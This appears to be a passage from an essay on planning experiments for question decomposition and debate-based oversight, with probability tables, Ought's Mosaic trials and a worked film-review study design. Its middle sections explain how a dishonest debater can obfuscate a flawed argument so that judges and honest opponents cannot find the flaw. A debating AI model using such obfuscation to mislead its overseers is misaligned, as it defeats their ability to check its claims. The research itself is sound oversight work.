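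| Possible fault | Probability before the crude trial | Probability after it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Step A | 20% | 26% |
| Step B | 60% | 77% |
| Hand-off | 30% | 39% |

The probabilities add up to more than 100 per cent because more than one fault may be present. All three have risen by the same proportion, so the ranking of suspected faults hasn't changed.

The ordering rule would put the crude trial first because it is short and will probably fail. The rule assumes that a failure ends the project, though few teams would abandon an idea because a rough first attempt failed. If the team instead responds to a failure by testing B and then A, it spends 1.6 weeks on average, compared with 1.8 weeks if it runs only the component tests. It may also discover a bad hand-off. But if the trial is so crude that it fails half the time even when all the parts are sound, the average rises to 2.0 weeks,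 which is longer than running only the component tests.

Relay was a trial of this kind. It could have revealed a problem with any part of the process, including parts nobody had thought of, but its failures were hard to trace to a cause. A crude trial is most useful when a team doesn't yet know what the components are. Once the team suspects a particular component, a component test is usually better.

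### Letting an oracle answer the uninformative questions

A team can also shorten a whole trial by supplying some of the answers, but it risks keeping only the parts that are easy to run. Ought added oracles to Mosaic to avoid this. The oracles answered the subquestions that would provide the least evidence about whether decomposition could work, and ordinary participants answered the more informative ones.

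Suppose a worker asks four subquestions, and the people who receive them ask four more each. With the root, that makes 21 workspaces, or three and a half hours of work at ten minutes each. If an oracle answers all but the most doubtful of the first four subquestions, ordinary workers complete only six workspaces, which takes an hour. They still have to work through the doubtful branch and use its answer at the root.

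Using an oracle assumes that the experimenter can recognise which subquestions are uninformative. If a branch that looks easy would have failed, the oracle's answer hides the failure. Using an oracle also assumes that its answers are no more helpful than those of isolated workers. The team can make this more likely by limiting the length of its replies and not telling it the root question.

Both assumptions make the trial easier than a full tree, so a success with oracles is weaker evidence than a success without them. A failure is stronger evidence, because the team can't blame it on the branches that the oracles completed. Steinhardt similarly suggests building a software prototype in which one component cheats, for instance by looking up the answer, to see how well the system could ever perform. He warns that this may be counterproductive if that component is the main source of uncertainty,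 so in a trial of decomposition, an oracle should not write the subquestions.

### Following one branch

Ought introduced Most Interesting Branch so that its music-review trees would finish. In this method, the opposing experts agree on a single path to examine. For a tree with three full layers, where each question has six subquestions, this cuts the number of subquestions judges must settle from 258 to three.

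This can work because, as Barnes explained on AXRP, one debater searches the other's tree for a flawed leaf. If the searcher can always find a flaw when there is one, surviving that search is good evidence for the whole argument. If they can't, checking one path provides very little evidence. Suppose only one of the 216 questions in the bottom layer has a bad answer. An honest expert who knows where it is can lead the judge straight to it, but an expert who picks a branch at random each time will reach it, on average, once in 216 attempts.

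Barnes and Christiano explain in *Debate update* how an honest expert can know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Their example uses RSA-2048, a very large number whose prime factors nobody has published. A dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to be able to factor RSA-2048 to say reliably which one.

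They did not expect this example to cause trouble in practice, because a judge might see that factoring is unusually hard. But in their physics debates, the first branches of a dishonest argument gave no clue about which half of the tree contained the mistake. They called such arguments obfuscated and had no way to distinguish them from honest arguments that are also long and depend on many steps.

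*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by changing who picks the branch. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. The prover must then choose a probability to dispute and say whether it is too high or too low. An estimator who suspects a hidden flaw can give low probabilities without finding the flaw, and wins on average if the prover can't show that any of them is unreasonable.

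This also makes it harder to defend some correct arguments. For example, if an argument needs ten independent subclaims, each 99 per cent likely, it has a 90 per cent chance of being sound. If the estimator puts each at 95 per cent, the estimated chance falls to 60 per cent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee that an honest prover can win therefore applies only if there is a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities. They corrected their definition of stability after finding an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes another protocol, with worst-case guarantees for a stronger standard, under which a debater's strategy has to be best whatever the opponent does. Both results are theoretical, so a team can't assume that human experts will play as well as the proofs require.

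Before using Most Interesting Branch, a team could put mistakes into a few arguments and ask the honest experts to find them. This would take an afternoon. If the experts can't find the mistakes, the team should either check branches at random or keep the trees small enough to check completely. Following one branch is more promising for disputes about a short review than for physics problems, because an expert can often point to a quotation that contradicts a claim about the review.

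### Simple experiments and toy experiments

Results from small trials can be misleading. In an online discussion of advice to test ideas early, one AI researcher warned against spending too much effort on toy examples. In his experience, improvements to neural networks on toy problems often disappear on real ones, and many published reinforcement-learning methods don't work because their inventors tested them only on easy cases. He recommended testing on tasks as varied and complex as possible.

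He still thought the experiment should be as simple as possible, but he distinguished a simple experiment from a toy one. Someone with an idea for training a language model could save time by first writing a good prompt for an existing model. That experiment is simple but not a toy, because it uses a real model rather than a tiny or hard-coded one. By this definition, the hand-coded program that replaced the human in Christiano and colleagues' experiments was a toy.

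A failure on a toy problem can be much more informative than a success. The researcher who gave the original advice had spent several months with colleagues on a project about learning people's values, which came to nothing. They used Bayesian neural networks, which are supposed to estimate their own uncertainty. A few months later, an engineer found that many such algorithms, including theirs, often failed on simple four-dimensional problems. Nobody wrote up the finding, so others can't check it, but a similar test at the start might have saved the group most of that time.

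A small test supports a negative conclusion only if it is easier than the real task in every way that matters. The Mosaic reading sessions don't meet this condition, because their 90-second limit was tighter than the hypothesis requires. A team can reconcile the two pieces of advice by first looking for an early failure on one easy, realistic task, then moving to other kinds of task as soon as it succeeds.

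### A worked design

Ought's film-review experiment left open whether people with little context can find the right questions. The design below tests one layer of this process. All the numbers are estimates for planning.

The experiment tests whether people who have not read a review can write subquestions whose answers help someone else judge a statement about it. A worker gets one statement, such as "The reviewer admired the film's politics," and ten minutes to write four subquestions. An oracle who has read the review answers each with a quotation of up to 200 characters, or replies that nothing in the review answers it. A judge sees the statement, the subquestions and the replies, and decides whether the statement is true.

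For comparison, the oracle also answers four questions that are the same for every review, such as what the reviewer liked most. A different judge sees those answers. Each judge gets up to 800 characters of quotations, so any difference in accuracy should come from the subquestions. The oracle doesn't see the statement and gets all eight questions in random order, which makes it harder for it to favour one set.

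The materials are 80 statements about 80 reviews, half of them true. Different people write the statements before the trial, and two more readers must agree on whether each is true. This avoids Ought's problems with unclear claims and with experts who chose claims that suited their own trees.

Eight people each practise writing subquestions for five statements, read the reviews to see what they missed, and then write subquestions for ten other statements. Twenty judges each assess eight statements, four with each kind of subquestion, and never see the same review twice. None of the judges write subquestions. The stages run one after another, so a spreadsheet and messages are enough, and the team can avoid Ought's mistake of building an app first.

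People are a better choice than language models for a first trial, since a model may have seen the reviews in training. The choice matters especially for the judges because, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), weak models can respond differently from people to the same form of oversight. A model could help the oracle find quotations, because a text search can confirm that they are genuine, but a person should check that they answer the question.

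A pilot with 20 separate statements comes first. Some judges see only the statements. If they get 14 or more right, the statements are too easy to guess. Other judges see answers to subquestions written by someone who *has* read the review. If they get fewer than 14 right, either the quotations are too short or the judges can't use them, and there is no point in testing isolated writers yet. Judges who guess would reach 14 about 6 per cent of the time, and judges who are 85 per cent accurate would fall short of it about 2 per cent of the time.

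In the main trial, the workers' subquestions fail unless they lead to at least eight more correct verdicts out of 80 than the stock questions. Suppose judges are 60 per cent accurate with the stock questions. If the workers' subquestions raise this to 80 per cent, they will still fail about 7 per cent of the time. If they make no difference, they will still pass about 11 per cent of the time. If these are the only two possibilities, someone who was undecided beforehand should be about 7 per cent confident in the claim after a failure and 89 per cent after a success. The trial is too small to detect a modest improvement reliably.

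| Work | Pilot (hours) | Main trial (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking statements, including one in five that the team discards | 12.5 | 50.0 |
| Writing subquestions, including practice | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| Reading reviews and finding quotations | 4.3 | 28.0 |
| Judging | 1.3 | 8.0 |
| Total | 23.1 | 106.0 |

The experiment needs about 129 hours of participants' time, which is less than Ought's participants put in each week in October 2019. At $25 an hour, that comes to roughly $3,200. The team allows one week for the pilot and three for the main trial. It can stop early if the workers' subquestions are so far behind that even a perfect result on the remaining statements couldn't produce a lead of eight. If the team runs out of time, it applies the same 10-point margin to the statements it has finished, provided there are at least 60.

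| Outcome | Most likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Judges can guess the statements in the pilot | The wording gives away the answer | Write new statements and repeat the pilot |
| An informed reader's subquestions don't help in the pilot | The quotations are too short, or the judges need practice | Allow 300 characters, then train the judges if that doesn't help |
| The lead is below eight in the main trial | Isolated workers don't ask for the right information | Try one new method of writing subquestions on new reviews, and stop work on deeper trees for this material if that fails too |
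| The lead is eight or more | Isolated workers can divide a simple question usefully | Replace the oracle on one subquestion per review with workers who can read only 650 characters, and repeat the first trial on a different kind of text |
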